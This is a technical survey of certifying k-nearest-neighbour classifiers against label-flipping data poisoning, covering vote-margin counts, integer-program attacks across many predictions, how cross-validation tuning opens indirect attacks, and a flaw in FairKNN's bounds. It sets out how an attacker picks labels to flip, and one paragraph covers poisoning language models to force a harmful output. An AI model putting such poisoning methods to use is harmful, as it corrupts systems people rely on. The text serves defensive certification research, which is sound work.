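| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A | A | B | A | A | B | A |
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

A's votes add up to 2.09 and B's to 0.50, a lead of 1.59. Relabelling the nearest neighbour cuts the lead by 2.00, so B wins by 1.50 to 1.09. Overturning the prediction now takes one flip, compared with two when the votes were equal. If an expert has verified the nearest label and the attacker cannot change it, flipping the next two heaviest votes for A cuts the lead by only 1.50, so the attack takes three flips. Verifying that one label therefore raises the certified radius for this input from zero to two.

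Weighting can also make a prediction harder to overturn. If four neighbours labelled A are at distance 1 and three labelled B are at distance 10, an equal vote gives A a 4–3 win that one flip overturns. Weighting votes by inverse distance makes the result 4.0 to 0.3, so the attacker needs two flips.

With three or more classes, flipping the heaviest winning votes is not always best. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* applies its largest-first count to each rival C. A vote of weight w cuts the winner's lead over C by 2w if it moves from the winner to C, and by w if it moves from a third label to C. The smallest count across all rivals is the exact number of flips needed to overturn the prediction.

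The repetition is necessary because another class may need fewer flips than the runner-up to overtake the winner. Suppose thirteen neighbours vote. Eight A's and four C's lie at distance 1 and have a weight of 1 each, and one B at distance 0.2 has a weight of 5. The totals are 8 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C. Putting B ahead takes two flips, because each flip reduces A's lead of three over B by at most two. But relabelling the B as C raises C's total to 9, so C beats A after one flip, even though A's total is still 8.

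This method was designed for wide neural networks. The paper rewrites their predictions as a weighted vote in which every training example is a neighbour. Some of those weights are negative, which cannot happen with distance weights. A training example labelled C with a negative weight lowers C's total, so the attacker may gain by relabelling it as A.

Forcing a chosen label is harder still when votes have weights, because switching the heaviest vote first can fail. In an example from Faliszewski and colleagues, one candidate has two votes of weight 4, another has one vote of weight 5, and the chosen candidate has one vote of weight 2. Switching the weight-5 vote to the chosen candidate raises its total to 7, but the rival with two votes still has 8. Switching one of the weight-4 votes instead leaves totals of 4, 5 and 6, and the chosen candidate wins.

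Faliszewski and colleagues avoid this problem by first fixing the chosen candidate's final total. They take the heaviest votes from every rival above that total until none exceeds it, then take the heaviest remaining votes until the chosen candidate reaches it. They repeat this for each total that a rival could have after losing some of its heaviest votes. There are few enough of these totals for the search to be fast, and it gives the exact answer when weights are positive. The 2026 paper allows more general weights and gives only lower and upper bounds. The lower bound ignores every rival except the current winner, and the upper bound is the number of flips used by an attack that makes one flip at a time and recalculates the totals after each.

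The election results also cover an attacker who has a limited budget and must pay more to corrupt some labels than others. If the votes have equal weight, the problem stays easy even when prices differ. If both weights and prices differ, it becomes NP-complete, even for two candidates, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. It is easy again if either the prices or the weights are small whole numbers. At k = 7 this difficulty doesn't matter, because there are only 128 sets of neighbours to try.

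### Equal distances

A tie in distance can change which examples vote. In the running example, suppose an eighth training example, labelled B, is exactly as far from the input as the seventh neighbour, which is labelled A. Only one of them can vote. If the A votes, the count is 5–2 and the attacker needs two flips. If the B votes, the count is 4–3 and one flip is enough. The certified radius therefore depends on how the tie is broken. If it is broken at random, the certified radius must be the worst-case value, which here is zero.

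According to the scikit-learn documentation, if neighbours k and k + 1 are equally distant but have different labels, the result depends on the order of the training data. Flipping a label doesn't change which example gets the vote as long as that order stays fixed. But if a script sorts the file by class before each run, the flip moves the example's row and can change which one gets the vote.

Jia and colleagues suggest ordering the training examples with a hash function, which turns each example's features and label into a practically unique number. Their experiments instead use each example's position in the dataset. This is the better choice for label flips, because if the hash includes the label, flipping the label can change the example's rank. Suppose k = 1 and two equally near examples are both labelled A. By the count, one flip will overturn the prediction. But relabelling the voter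 as B may lower its rank, so that the other example votes A in its place, and relabelling the other example instead may leave it ranked below the voter. The attacker could then need two flips. Theorem 1 remains valid, since one changed example still changes at most one voter, but its radius is no longer always exact.

### The procedure and its cost

For equal votes, the full calculation for one input is short:

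```
find the k nearest neighbours, settling equal distances by a fixed
    order that does not depend on labels
votes[c] = number of neighbours labelled c, for every class c
a = class with the most votes, using the tie rule if needed
flips = infinity
for each class c other than a:
    g = votes[a] - votes[c]
    if a wins ties against c:
        need = floor(g / 2) + 1
    else:
        need = ceil(g / 2)
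    flips = min(flips, need)
return a, flips, flips - 1
```

The procedure returns the prediction, the smallest number of flips that changes it, and the certified radius. The loop includes classes with no votes because the attacker can relabel neighbours as any class. Checking every class also handles ties for second place. For rNN, the first step instead finds every example within distance r of the input, and an input with no neighbours needs separate treatment.

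Finding the neighbours takes almost all the time, and kNN has to do that anyway. With n training examples and d features, a plain search takes about n × d steps. Counting the votes takes k more, and the loop passes once through the q classes. Weighted votes also require a sort for each rival class, which adds about q × k log k steps in total. The computation is this fast because it treats one prediction at a time. For a budget shared by many inputs, Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning*, only approximate the best two-class attack, and their running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of features.

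## Finding the worst damage one budget can do across many predictions

The procedure above treats each input separately, so it gives only a lower bound on accuracy when the attacker must use the same poisoned dataset for all of them. The gap between this bound and the true worst-case accuracy depends on how much the inputs' neighbourhoods overlap.

### Shared and separate neighbours

Take three test inputs with k = 3 and two classes, and suppose every neighbour votes for the correct label. Overturning any one prediction takes two flips. Against a budget of two, certificates computed input by input therefore guarantee an accuracy of zero. The true worst case depends on which training examples vote on which inputs. If we number the training examples, three possible arrangements are:

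| Neighbours of the three inputs | Most errors from two flips | Worst-case accuracy | Accuracy certified input by input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3, 1 2 4, 1 2 5 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 2 3, 2 3 4, 3 4 5 | 2 | 33% | 0% |
| 1 2 3, 4 5 6, 7 8 9 | 1 | 67% | 0% |

In the first row, flipping examples 1 and 2 overturns every prediction. In the second, flipping 2 and 3 overturns the first two predictions, but the third input still has two correct votes. In the last row, the inputs share no neighbours, so two flips can overturn only one prediction, and overturning all three would take six.

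Flips can also overturn more predictions together than they would separately. If the neighbourhoods are {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 5} and {1, 3, 6}, and the labels within each agree, one flip overturns nothing and two flips overturn at most one prediction, but flipping 1, 2 and 3 overturns all three. An attacker who picks the most damaging flip at each step has no basis for choosing the first one, because no single flip overturns a prediction.

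### The attack as an integer program

For two classes, let zᵢ be 1 if the attacker flips training label i and 0 otherwise, and let uⱼ be 1 if test input j ends up misclassified and 0 otherwise. Let Tⱼ be the neighbours of input j that carry its true label, and Oⱼ the neighbours that carry the other label. Let fⱼ be the net number of votes the true label must lose for the prediction to be wrong. If the prediction is correct before the attack, fⱼ is the flip count for that single input. If kNN already misclassifies the input, fⱼ is zero or negative.

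The attacker maximises Σⱼ uⱼ, the number of errors, subject to

- Σ zᵢ over Tⱼ − Σ zᵢ over Oⱼ ≥ fⱼuⱼ − |Oⱼ|(1 − uⱼ) for every test input j,
- Σ zᵢ over all training examples ≤ r, and
- every zᵢ and uⱼ is 0 or 1.

If uⱼ is 1, the first condition requires at least fⱼ net votes to leave the true label. If uⱼ is 0, it only requires the left side to be at least −|Oⱼ|, which is always true. The subtraction on the left is needed because relabelling a training example from A to B can break the prediction for a nearby input whose true label is A and repair the prediction for one whose true label is B. With more than two classes, the program needs a variable for each pair of training example and possible label, and an input counts as an error if any wrong label beats the true one.

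We can drop training examples that are not neighbours of any test input, and test inputs that would need more than r flips. If a solver still runs out of time, it can return an upper bound on the number of errors, which is enough for a valid certificate. Such bounds often come from allowing fractional flips. For the neighbourhoods 1 2 4, 2 3 5 and 1 3 6, flipping two-thirds of each of the labels 1, 2 and 3 uses a budget of two and produces two-thirds of an error on each input, for a total of two errors, whereas two whole flips can produce at most one.

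A cruder bound needs no solver. Let hᵢ be the number of test inputs that have training example i among their neighbours. Then r flips can change at most as many votes as the sum of the r largest hᵢ, and overturning prediction j takes at least fⱼ changed votes. Suppose there are 1,000 test inputs with k = 7, all correct and unanimous, and no training example votes on more than ten of them. Then 100 flips change at most 1,000 votes. Each prediction takes four changed votes to overturn, so at most 250 predictions can be overturned and the certified accuracy is at least 75%. Certifying each input separately gives a certified accuracy of zero, because 100 flips are enough to overturn any single prediction.

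No method is likely to solve the program quickly in every case, even for k = 3. A method that did could also decide whether a social network contains r people who are all friends with one another, which is an NP-complete problem. In the conversion, each person becomes a training example labelled A, and each friendship becomes a batch of more than r test inputs. Each input's three neighbours are the two friends and an extra example, also labelled A, that votes on no other input. Overturning a prediction takes two flips. Flipping the two friends overturns a whole batch, while flipping an extra example helps with one input at most. The best attack therefore flips the r people with the most friendships among themselves, which reveals whether any r people are all friends. Features can produce these neighbourhoods if there is one dimension per training example, so the argument doesn't rule out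 faster methods when there are only a few features.

### The easy case of one neighbour

When k = 1, each test input's prediction depends on a single training label, so no two flips affect the same prediction. For two classes, flipping training label i adds cᵢ − wᵢ errors, where cᵢ is the number of test inputs the label currently classifies correctly and wᵢ is the number it misclassifies. These gains add up, so the best attack flips the r labels with the largest gains, leaving out any whose gain is not positive. With more classes, the attacker gives each chosen example the label that is rarest among the true labels of the test inputs whose predictions depend on that example.

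Suppose four training examples control 4, 3, 2 and 1 of ten test inputs, all classified correctly. Two flips cause at most seven errors, so the worst-case accuracy is 30%. Input-by-input certificates give zero at any budget above zero, since a single vote never survives a flip. (The problem is easy only because the attacker cannot add points: *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022) proves that choosing the best points to add is NP-hard even at k = 1.)

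Gains add up in a similar way whenever the training data fall into groups that do not share voters. *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models* (Tavallali, Behzadan and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack designed around a classifier that replaces the training set with a few artificial points, or centroids. Each centroid takes the most common label in its cluster, the training examples closest to it, and gives that label to every input it is nearest to. If the centroids stay where they are, each training label influences only one of them. If the attacker flips just over half the labels in a cluster, the classifier gets the whole cluster wrong, so each flip causes up to two errors on the training set.

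The remaining step, choosing which clusters to attack, is a knapsack problem. Tavallali and colleagues suggest starting with the clusters that need the fewest flips, which is fast but can waste budget. With a budget of 10 flips and two clusters that need 3 and 9, this method attacks the first and leaves seven flips unused, although attacking the second would have caused about three times the damage. Dynamic programming avoids this mistake by building the best plan for a large problem from the best plans for smaller ones.

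### A near-optimal attack for larger k

kNN neighbourhoods usually overlap from one end of the dataset to the other, so there are no ready-made groups. The 2023 algorithm of Ihara Centurion and colleagues cuts the data into clusters in a way that separates few inputs from their neighbours, then treats the clusters as independent. It assumes two classes and an odd k. In the basic version the same n points serve as training and test data, and the goal is to maximise the number of points whose predicted label differs from their true one.

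The first step is to cut the data at random. Let γ(p) be the distance from point p to its k-th nearest neighbour, which is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones. The algorithm prepares random partitions at many scales, from fine to coarse, and assigns each point to a cell at a scale that suits its γ(p). A random shift in the choice of scale makes it unlikely that two close points end up at different scales. The result is a partition in which the chance of separating points p and q is at most

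ε × (distance from p to q) / (k × γ(p)),

where ε is an error tolerance that the user chooses. Each of p's k neighbours lies within γ(p), so the cut separates any one of them from p with probability at most ε/k. The chance that p loses at least one neighbour is therefore at most ε, and on average the cut affects at most εn points.

Next, the algorithm tries flipping every set of labels in each cluster, up to the budget, and records the most errors that each number of flips can cause there. This exhaustive search is possible in principle because the size of a cluster has a limit that depends on k, ε and the number of features d, but not on n.

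The last step divides the budget among the clusters by dynamic programming. Let best(i, s) be the most errors that s flips can cause in cluster i, and A(i, j) the most that j flips can cause in the first i clusters. Then

A(i, j) = the largest value of A(i − 1, t) + best(i, j − t), for t = 0, 1, …, j.

Suppose the search has found these values for two clusters:

| Flips spent in the cluster | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
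|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in cluster 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Errors in cluster 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

With a budget of two, the attacker should make both flips in cluster 1, which causes three errors. With a budget of three, the attacker should make all three flips in cluster 2, which causes five errors. Adding one flip to the two-flip plan would cause only four.

The search correctly predicts the effect of flips on every point that kept all its neighbours. The algorithm can go wrong only on points that the cut affected, so its expected damage is at least the true maximum minus εn. With 1,000 points and ε = 0.05, it falls short of the best attack by at most 50 errors on average. Ihara Centurion and colleagues prove the same guarantee for separate training and test sets, where they measure the loss as a fraction of the test set.

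Their aim is to find attacks, but the proof also gives a certificate. If the search scores only the unaffected points, the true maximum is at most the number of errors found plus the number of affected points, which can be counted after the cut. This bound holds for every run, not just on average.

The algorithm is nevertheless only of theoretical interest. Its running time is n × 2^(2^O(d + k/ε)), which is linear in n if d, k and ε are fixed, whereas trying all sets of flips is exponential in n. But with two features, k = 3 and ε = 0.1, the partition scales are powers of 2¹²⁰, and the proof allows a cluster to extend more than 10⁷² times the distance from a point to its third neighbour. On any real dataset, one cluster would almost certainly contain every point, so the exhaustive search would have to try every set of labels in the data, just as it would without the partition. The 2023 preprint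 reports no experiments. The later journal version corrects the limit on cluster size, but the running time has the same form.

### Certifying rNN predictions together

Jia and colleagues (2020, revised 2021) developed a joint certification that proves certain sets of predictions cannot all be successfully attacked at once, rather than looking for the best attack. It is fast enough to run on MNIST.

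The method groups test inputs so that no two inputs in a group have the same predicted label. Each training example has one label, so it can be a winning vote for at most one input in the group. An attacker who changes or removes e training examples therefore takes away at most e winning votes across the group. If two inputs had the same predicted label, one training example could be a winning vote for both, and changing or removing it could take away two winning votes.

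The proof is generous to the attacker about the other side of the vote: it allows every runner-up in the group to gain e votes. With margin gᵢ, input i then falls only if it also loses at least

gᵢ − e + I(aᵢ > bᵢ)

winning votes, where the last term, as in Theorem 1, is 1 if the winner keeps ties. These losses have to add up to no more than e across the group. The worst case is that the attacker overturns the inputs with the smallest margins first, until the e votes run out.

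For example, let e = 3 and take two correctly classified inputs with different predicted labels, each with a margin of five and a winner that loses ties. Three changes can reduce a margin by six, so they can overturn either prediction alone. But each prediction has to lose at least two winning votes, and because their labels differ, overturning both would take at least four changes. At least one prediction therefore survives, so the certified accuracy is 50% instead of zero.

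The argument works for rNN because adding a training example inside the radius does not remove any existing voter. In kNN, an added example can displace a winning vote that the attacker did not alter, so the limit of e lost votes across the group no longer holds. Jia and colleagues therefore conclude that kNN does not support joint certification. But flipping a label does not displace any neighbour, so the proof also holds for kNN if the attacker can only flip labels.

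A group cannot contain more inputs than there are classes, so a ten-class test set of 10,000 inputs needs at least 1,000 groups. The overall bound averages the groups' results, which amounts to giving the attacker a new budget for each group. The grouping also ignores distance, so two inputs with the same predicted label cannot share a group even if they are so far apart that no training example could vote on both.

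How the inputs are grouped also matters. An input with a margin above about 2e is safe on its own, and one with a margin below about e will fail in any group, so neither should be included in a group. ISLAND, the better of two grouping methods that Jia and colleagues test, sets both kinds aside. It then forms a group from the remaining input with the largest margin in each class, and repeats until none are left. On MNIST with 1,000 poisoned examples, joint certification raises rNN's certified accuracy by 15.1 percentage points over individual certification.

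### Later work on collective certificates

Most later work on collective certificates, which cover a whole test set at once, concerns either single neural networks or votes among trained models. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), studies bagging, in which many models train on different samples of the data and vote on each input. They formulate the attack as an integer program much like the one above, with a variable for each model the attacker corrupts.

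In one of their experiments, an attacker can corrupt one of 20 models, which are tested on 10,000 inputs from the Electricity dataset. Certifying each prediction separately gives 142 that could change, because each of them could be changed by corrupting some model. But corrupting any single model can change at most 85 of them, which is why the collective method gives a lower count. This advantage tends to shrink as the budget grows. On the Bank dataset, the collective method reduces the number of predictions that could change by 30% when the attacker controls one of 20 models, but by less than 5% when the attacker controls five.

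In bagging, all test inputs share the same 20 voters, so an attack on one input often harms many others. In kNN, inputs from different regions have different voters, so a collective certificate should improve more on certifying each input separately.

Chen and colleagues also reduce the computation by splitting the test set into pieces, solving the program for each piece with the full budget, and adding up the damage. Larger pieces give a tighter bound if the solver finishes. On CIFAR10 with 50 models and the smallest budget they tried, separate certificates guarantee that 8,221 of 10,000 predictions stay the same. Under a time limit, solving the program for the whole test set raises this to 8,393, and splitting the test set raises it to 8,694. The same split would work for the kNN program.

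Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) developed collective certificates specifically for label flips, for neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph. One of their tests uses a citation network with 20 labelled training nodes and lets the attacker flip four labels. No prediction is safe for any of the networks they tested when each is certified separately, but the collective certificate guarantees that more than 40% of predictions survive for every network they plotted. The choice of certificate can also change which network looks best. At two flips, a network called APPNP has the most predictions certified separately, but another, SGC, has the most certified collectively.

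The collective results also show an unexplained plateau. For SGC, the share of predictions that survive falls by 25.6 percentage points between one flip and two, but by only 0.8 points between four and five. Extrapolating from small budgets would therefore badly overestimate the damage from larger ones.

This method is exact for very wide networks, but according to *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), it is practical only up to a few hundred training points. That paper's faster method scales to CIFAR10 but certifies each input separately. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) put the data changes, every training step and the final test into one program, which can maximise the total number of test errors. So far they have solved it exactly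 only for small linear models. The kNN program is much simpler than either because it doesn't have to represent training.

When the training set is tiny, trying every way the attacker could divide the budget can be enough. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) certifies classifiers that learn from a handful of examples per class. Its collective method tries every way of dividing the poisoned examples among the classes, and with four poisoned examples and five classes there are only 126. With four poisoned examples on the CIFAR-FS image dataset, the method certifies 94% accuracy, compared with 37% for an earlier method, FCert. This difference overstates the benefit of collective certification, because the new classifier also uses the text of the class names and is more accurate even without an attack.

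Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extend collective certificates to language models that vote on each word or word fragment of an answer. They train 20 copies of a model on separate parts of a dataset and certify 100 prompts at a time. If the attacker wants to change the first fragment in any way, certifying the prompts together raises the share certified only from 45.5% to 46.3%, for OLMo-1B with nine poisoned examples. If the attacker wants to force one particular harmful fragment, the share rises from 54.8% to 99.0%. This second gain needs checking, because the program as printed lets the attacker change only the models that already vote for the harmful fragment, which an attacker would leave alone.

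## When flips outside the neighbourhood matter

The count for a single prediction assumes that nobody used the labels to choose k, the distance measure or the set of training examples. People often choose k by trying several values on the labelled data, so a flip anywhere in the training set can change the choice of k and, through it, the prediction.

### How labels influence the choice of k

Cross-validation estimates how well a setting will work on new data by hiding part of the training set and predicting its labels from the rest. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* describes the usual version, in which the analyst splits the training set into p groups, called folds, tests on each fold after training on the others, and averages the p error rates. To tune kNN, the analyst does this for every candidate k and keeps the one with the lowest average error. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each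 fold is a single example. For kNN, this means predicting each training example's label by a vote of its k nearest neighbours among the other examples and counting the mistakes.

A training label therefore matters in two more ways. It votes on nearby held-out examples, and it is treated as the correct answer when its own example is held out.

Suppose a query's nearest neighbour is an A and the next two are B's, so that k = 1 predicts A and k = 3 predicts B. Leave-one-out cross-validation finds 4 errors for k = 1 and 5 for k = 3, so the analyst uses k = 1. Far from the query is a cluster in which every label is A. An attacker relabels one example there as B:

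| | Errors at k = 1 | Errors at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flip | 4 | 5 |
| The flipped example, now a B among A's | +1 | +1 |
| Two examples whose nearest neighbour is the flipped one | +2 | 0 |
| After the flip | 7 | 6 |

At k = 3, each of the two nearby examples still has two A neighbours, which outvote the new B. Cross-validation now selects k = 3, which changes the query's prediction to B even though none of its neighbours' labels changed.

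In this example the certified radius was zero anyway, as it is for any prediction at k = 1. But if an expert had verified the nearest label, the prediction would be safe against any number of flips according to the count, yet the distant flip would still change it.

The count can also give too large a radius when no labels are verified. Suppose the query's seven nearest labels are A A A B B B B, and cross-validation chooses between k = 3, which has 4 errors, and k = 7, which has 5. At k = 3 the vote is 3–0, so the count gives a radius of one. Suppose also that the distant cluster already contains one stray B, and the attacker relabels an example next to it as B. The relabelled example becomes an error at both values of k. Two other examples have both B's among their three nearest neighbours, so they become errors at k = 3 but not at k = 7, where A still wins by 5–2. The totals are again 7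 errors at k = 3 and 6 at k = 7. Cross-validation therefore selects k = 7, and B wins the query by 4–3, so the true radius is zero.

This attack needs two candidate values of k with similar error counts, which are common because nearby values of k share most of their voters. In *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks*, Li, Wang and Wang (2022) call the effect of changing k "indirect influence" and the effect of changing the query's neighbours direct influence. Jia and colleagues check only examples near the query, an approach that Li and colleagues describe as unsound in their later work on deleted examples. That criticism applies to a classifier that retunes k on labels the attacker can change, but the theorem of Jia and colleagues is correct for a k fixed in advance.

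Retuning does not always help the attacker. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) studied poisoned points added to the training data of classifiers such as logistic regression. These points changed both the model and the tuned strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. Earlier analyses had kept this strength constant and so overestimated what the attacker could do. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) reached the same conclusion for more kinds of regularisation. Moving to a larger k when the labels look noisier is a similar reaction and may well protect average accuracy, but a certificate for one prediction still has to allow for the change in k.

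### How FairKNN handles tuning

FairKNN, Li and colleagues' method for data with biased labels, certifies a prediction only if it would stay the same for every dataset within n label flips of the observed one, with k retuned on each. It does this without listing the datasets.

The first step finds a lower and an upper bound on the cross-validation error of each candidate k. FairKNN looks at each held-out example and asks what n flips among its k neighbours could do to its prediction. With k = 5, two classes and n = 1, the possibilities are:

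| Neighbours with the example's own label | Prediction after at most one flip | Counts in lower bound | Counts in upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 4 | Always right | No | No |
| 3 or 2 | Right or wrong, depending on the flip | No | Yes |
| 1 or 0 | Always wrong | Yes | Yes |

Next, FairKNN discards every k that cannot have the lowest error. In Li and colleagues' example, four candidates have error ranges of 10–20%, 10–30%, 30–40% and 30–50%. The first candidate's error cannot exceed 20%, so FairKNN discards the last two and keeps the first two.

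Finally, FairKNN checks the vote on the query for each remaining k, with the full budget of n flips. If the original label always wins, FairKNN returns "certified". Otherwise it returns "unknown", because the prediction may still be safe.

The method can also cover changes to the query. Li and colleagues test "individual fairness", which requires the prediction to stay the same if the person's gender or race changes, and "ε-fairness", which also lets each numerical feature change by up to 1% of its range. Such changes can alter the distances, so FairKNN bounds the distance to each training example and treats every example that could be among the nearest k as a possible voter.

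### Results and the comparison with enumeration

Li and colleagues tested FairKNN on six datasets from fairness research, with a budget of 1, 10 or 50 flips depending on the size of the dataset. The last two columns add the fairness requirements for gender:

| Dataset | Examples | Flips | Certified against flips | Also individual fairness | Also ε-fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 52 | 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
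| Student (school grades) | 649 | 1 | 60.0% | 44.6% | 32.3% |
| German (credit risk) | 1,000 | 10 | 48.0% | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| Compas (reoffending risk) | 10,500 | 10 | 95.0% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| Default (loan default) | 30,000 | 50 | 83.2% | 73.3% | 64.4% |
| Adult (earnings) | 48,842 | 50 | 76.2% | 52.5% | 43.6% |

These rates do not show which dataset is most robust, because the budget is 1% of the labels for German but about 0.1% for Compas and Adult. They also do not measure the classifier's fairness, since a certified prediction can still be wrong.

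On the two smallest datasets, Li and colleagues could check FairKNN against full enumeration, which makes every possible single flip, retunes k and predicts again:

| Dataset | Safe by enumeration | Certified by FairKNN | Time per input, enumeration | Time per input, FairKNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 50.0% | 33.3% | 1.7 s | 0.2 s |
| Student | 70.8% | 60.0% | 23.0 s | 0.2 s |

FairKNN therefore found two-thirds of the safe predictions on Salary and about 85% on Student. These percentages would fit test sets of about 6 people for Salary and 65 for Student. If so, FairKNN missed only one person's safe prediction on Salary. Enumeration is impossible at the larger budgets, so nobody knows how many safe predictions FairKNN missed there. On Compas, the missed predictions can make up at most 5% of the test inputs.

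### Why FairKNN is conservative

FairKNN misses safe predictions mainly because it lets the attacker reuse the same budget of n flips. When it computes the error bounds, it allows a new set of n flips for each held-out example, although a real attack has to use the same flips for all of them. It then compares one candidate's best case with another's worst case, even if no single set of flips could produce both. The vote check allows another n flips. In the first example above, the attacker used the only flip in the distant cluster and had none left to change votes at k = 3, but FairKNN would still allow one there.

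The flips can also affect anyone's label. Li and colleagues are concerned with bias against a protected group, but they assume no knowledge of which labels are wrong, so FairKNN also guards against errors in the labels of people outside that group.

A more serious problem is that a single candidate k below 2n makes FairKNN return "unknown" for every query. With so few neighbours, n flips can give any held-out example a majority for its own label, so the lower bound on the error is zero and FairKNN never discards that k. The vote check then fails, because it requires a lead of more than 2n votes and there are fewer than 2n voters. With Adult's budget of 50 flips, every candidate must be at least 100 to avoid this.

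Li and colleagues give an example range of candidate values for k that starts at 1. The printed algorithm could not have certified anything with that range, so the experiments must have used either a list that starts higher or code that differs from the paper. Anyone reproducing the results needs to know which.

If an attacker can flip only one label, a program can check exactly whether any flip changes the prediction, without repeating the whole cross-validation. In leave-one-out cross-validation, a flip can change the outcome only for the flipped example and for those that have it among their neighbours. The program can store the original votes and, for each flip, update the few that it affects, choose k again and classify the query. With ten flips, there are far too many combinations to check this way.

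### A gap in the error bounds

FairKNN is mostly too conservative, but its error bounds omit one effect of a flip. For each held-out example, the bounds account for flips among the neighbours but keep the example's own label fixed as the right answer. In the first example above, the flipped point itself added an error at both values of k, and the bounds would not include that error.

A small dataset shows that this can produce a false certificate. Place the training examples on a line:

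- one example x at 0, labelled A,
- three A's at 1 and ten more at 2, and
- six B's at −1.5 and ten more at −2.5.

Suppose there is also a second copy of this arrangement far away, with the query in place of x. Leave-one-out is used to choose between k = 3 and k = 9, and the attacker can flip at most one label.

The three nearest neighbours of x are A's and the next six are B's, so x is classified correctly at k = 3 and incorrectly at k = 9. For every other training example, all nine nearest neighbours share its label. One flip among the neighbours cannot change any of these results, so FairKNN's lower and upper bounds on the number of errors are both zero at k = 3 and both one at k = 9, and it discards k = 9. At k = 3 the query has three votes for A and none for B, so FairKNN certifies the prediction A.

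Now relabel x as B:

| | Errors at k = 3 | Errors at k = 9 | Selected k | Query's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0 | 1 | 3 | A |
| After x becomes a B | 1 | 0 | 9 | B |

One flip has overturned a certified prediction. It moved the two error counts in opposite directions because the candidates disagreed about x.

At most r held-out examples can have their own labels flipped, so FairKNN should correct its bounds by subtracting r errors from each lower bound and adding r to each upper bound. With folds of equal size, it should therefore keep every k whose original lower bound is at most 2r errors above the smallest original upper bound. This raises the cutoff by 20 errors (2 percentage points) for German and 100 errors (0.2 points) for Adult.

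The repair can only lower the certified rates in the results table, and only a new run would show by how much. The comparison with enumeration gives no sign of false certificates, but it reports totals, which could hide a few. (The deletion-based test by the same team does keep track of the held-out examples that it removes.)

A safer alternative is to require that the vote survive at every candidate k. This needs no error bounds, and it holds however the analyst or the attacker chooses k from the candidates. Li and colleagues mention using their method similarly, with a larger set of possible k values to cover tampering with the tuning step itself. However, this requirement leaves more predictions uncertified, especially if the candidates include small values of k.

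### Other steps that use labels

The folds themselves can depend on the labels. scikit-learn's *GridSearchCV*, a standard tool for choosing settings, uses stratified folds by default for classifiers, which have about the same mix of classes in each fold. If eight examples labelled A A A A B B B B are split into two such folds in file order, the first fold contains examples 1, 2, 5 and 6. Changing example 3 to a B can change the first fold to 1, 2, 3 and 5, so example 6 changes folds although its own label stayed the same. FairKNN's bounds assume that the folds stay the same, so they are not valid for stratified folds even after the repair above.

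Class balancing has a larger effect. Suppose a training set has 900 A's and 100 B's, and the analyst keeps all the B's and a random 100 of the A's. After one flip from A to B, the analyst has to keep 101 A's, and the random draw may pick a very different set, so a single flip can replace many of a query's neighbours. Some analysts instead copy examples from the rare class. If they make three copies of each B, one flip in the original file changes several votes. Li and colleagues balanced their datasets by downsampling and upweighting before running FairKNN. If that step used the class labels, as it usually does, their certificates cover flips in the balanced data but not in the original files.

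Labels can also shape the distance measure. Metric learning looks for a distance that brings items of the same class closer together, and it is often combined with kNN (*Provably Robust Metric Learning*, 2020). Suppose an example labelled A differs from the query by 2 units in one feature, and one labelled B differs by 3 units in another. A is nearer if both features count equally. If the learned distance doubles the weight of the first feature, A is 4 units away and B becomes the nearest neighbour. With two classes, flipping one label also reverses whether that example matches the class of each of the other n − 1 examples.

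*Robust Mahalanobis Metric Learning via Geometric Approximation Algorithms* (Ihara Centurion, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2019) gives a method for learning a Mahalanobis distance, which rescales and combines the features before measuring ordinary distance. The method looks for the distance that violates the fewest similarity and dissimilarity constraints, and it finds a nearly optimal one even if an adversary has corrupted a small fraction of the labels. But a nearly optimal distance can still give a query different neighbours than the optimal one would, so the result does not certify individual predictions.

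The same problem arises when a neural network learns its features from the exposed labels. *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels* (2020) runs kNN on the internal features of a network trained on corrupted labels, uses the votes to correct the labels, and trains the network again. It relies on the observation that the deep layers still extract useful features from corrupted data. That may work well against noise, but a worst-case count would need a limit on how far flips chosen by an attacker can move the features, which counting votes does not provide. Feature selection can fail in the same way, because dropping a feature changes all the distances.

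Labels and neighbours are similarly separate in graph neural networks, which make predictions for linked items. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) gives one certificate for label flips and another for changes to the links.

### Fixing these steps without the exposed labels

The simplest remedy is to use labels the attacker could change only in the vote. An analyst can set k in advance, learn the features from unlabelled data, use a standard distance and not rebalance the classes. Label flips can then no longer change which points are neighbours, so the vote count gives the exact radius.

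If some labels are trustworthy, the analyst can use them for tuning. In the earlier example with 800 verified labels out of 1,000, the analyst would choose k by cross-validation on the 800 alone, and all 1,000 examples could then vote on new inputs. The held-out examples and the examples that vote on them must both come from the verified set, because flipped labels among the voters can cause errors on correctly labelled examples. In the first example above, two of the three new errors at k = 1 were of this kind.

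Some research suggests that tuning does not need clean labels. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) argues that even a small noisy validation set is reliable for choosing between models. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) uses noisy validation data to correct labels, and justifies this for large datasets in which the true label is still the most common one within each class.

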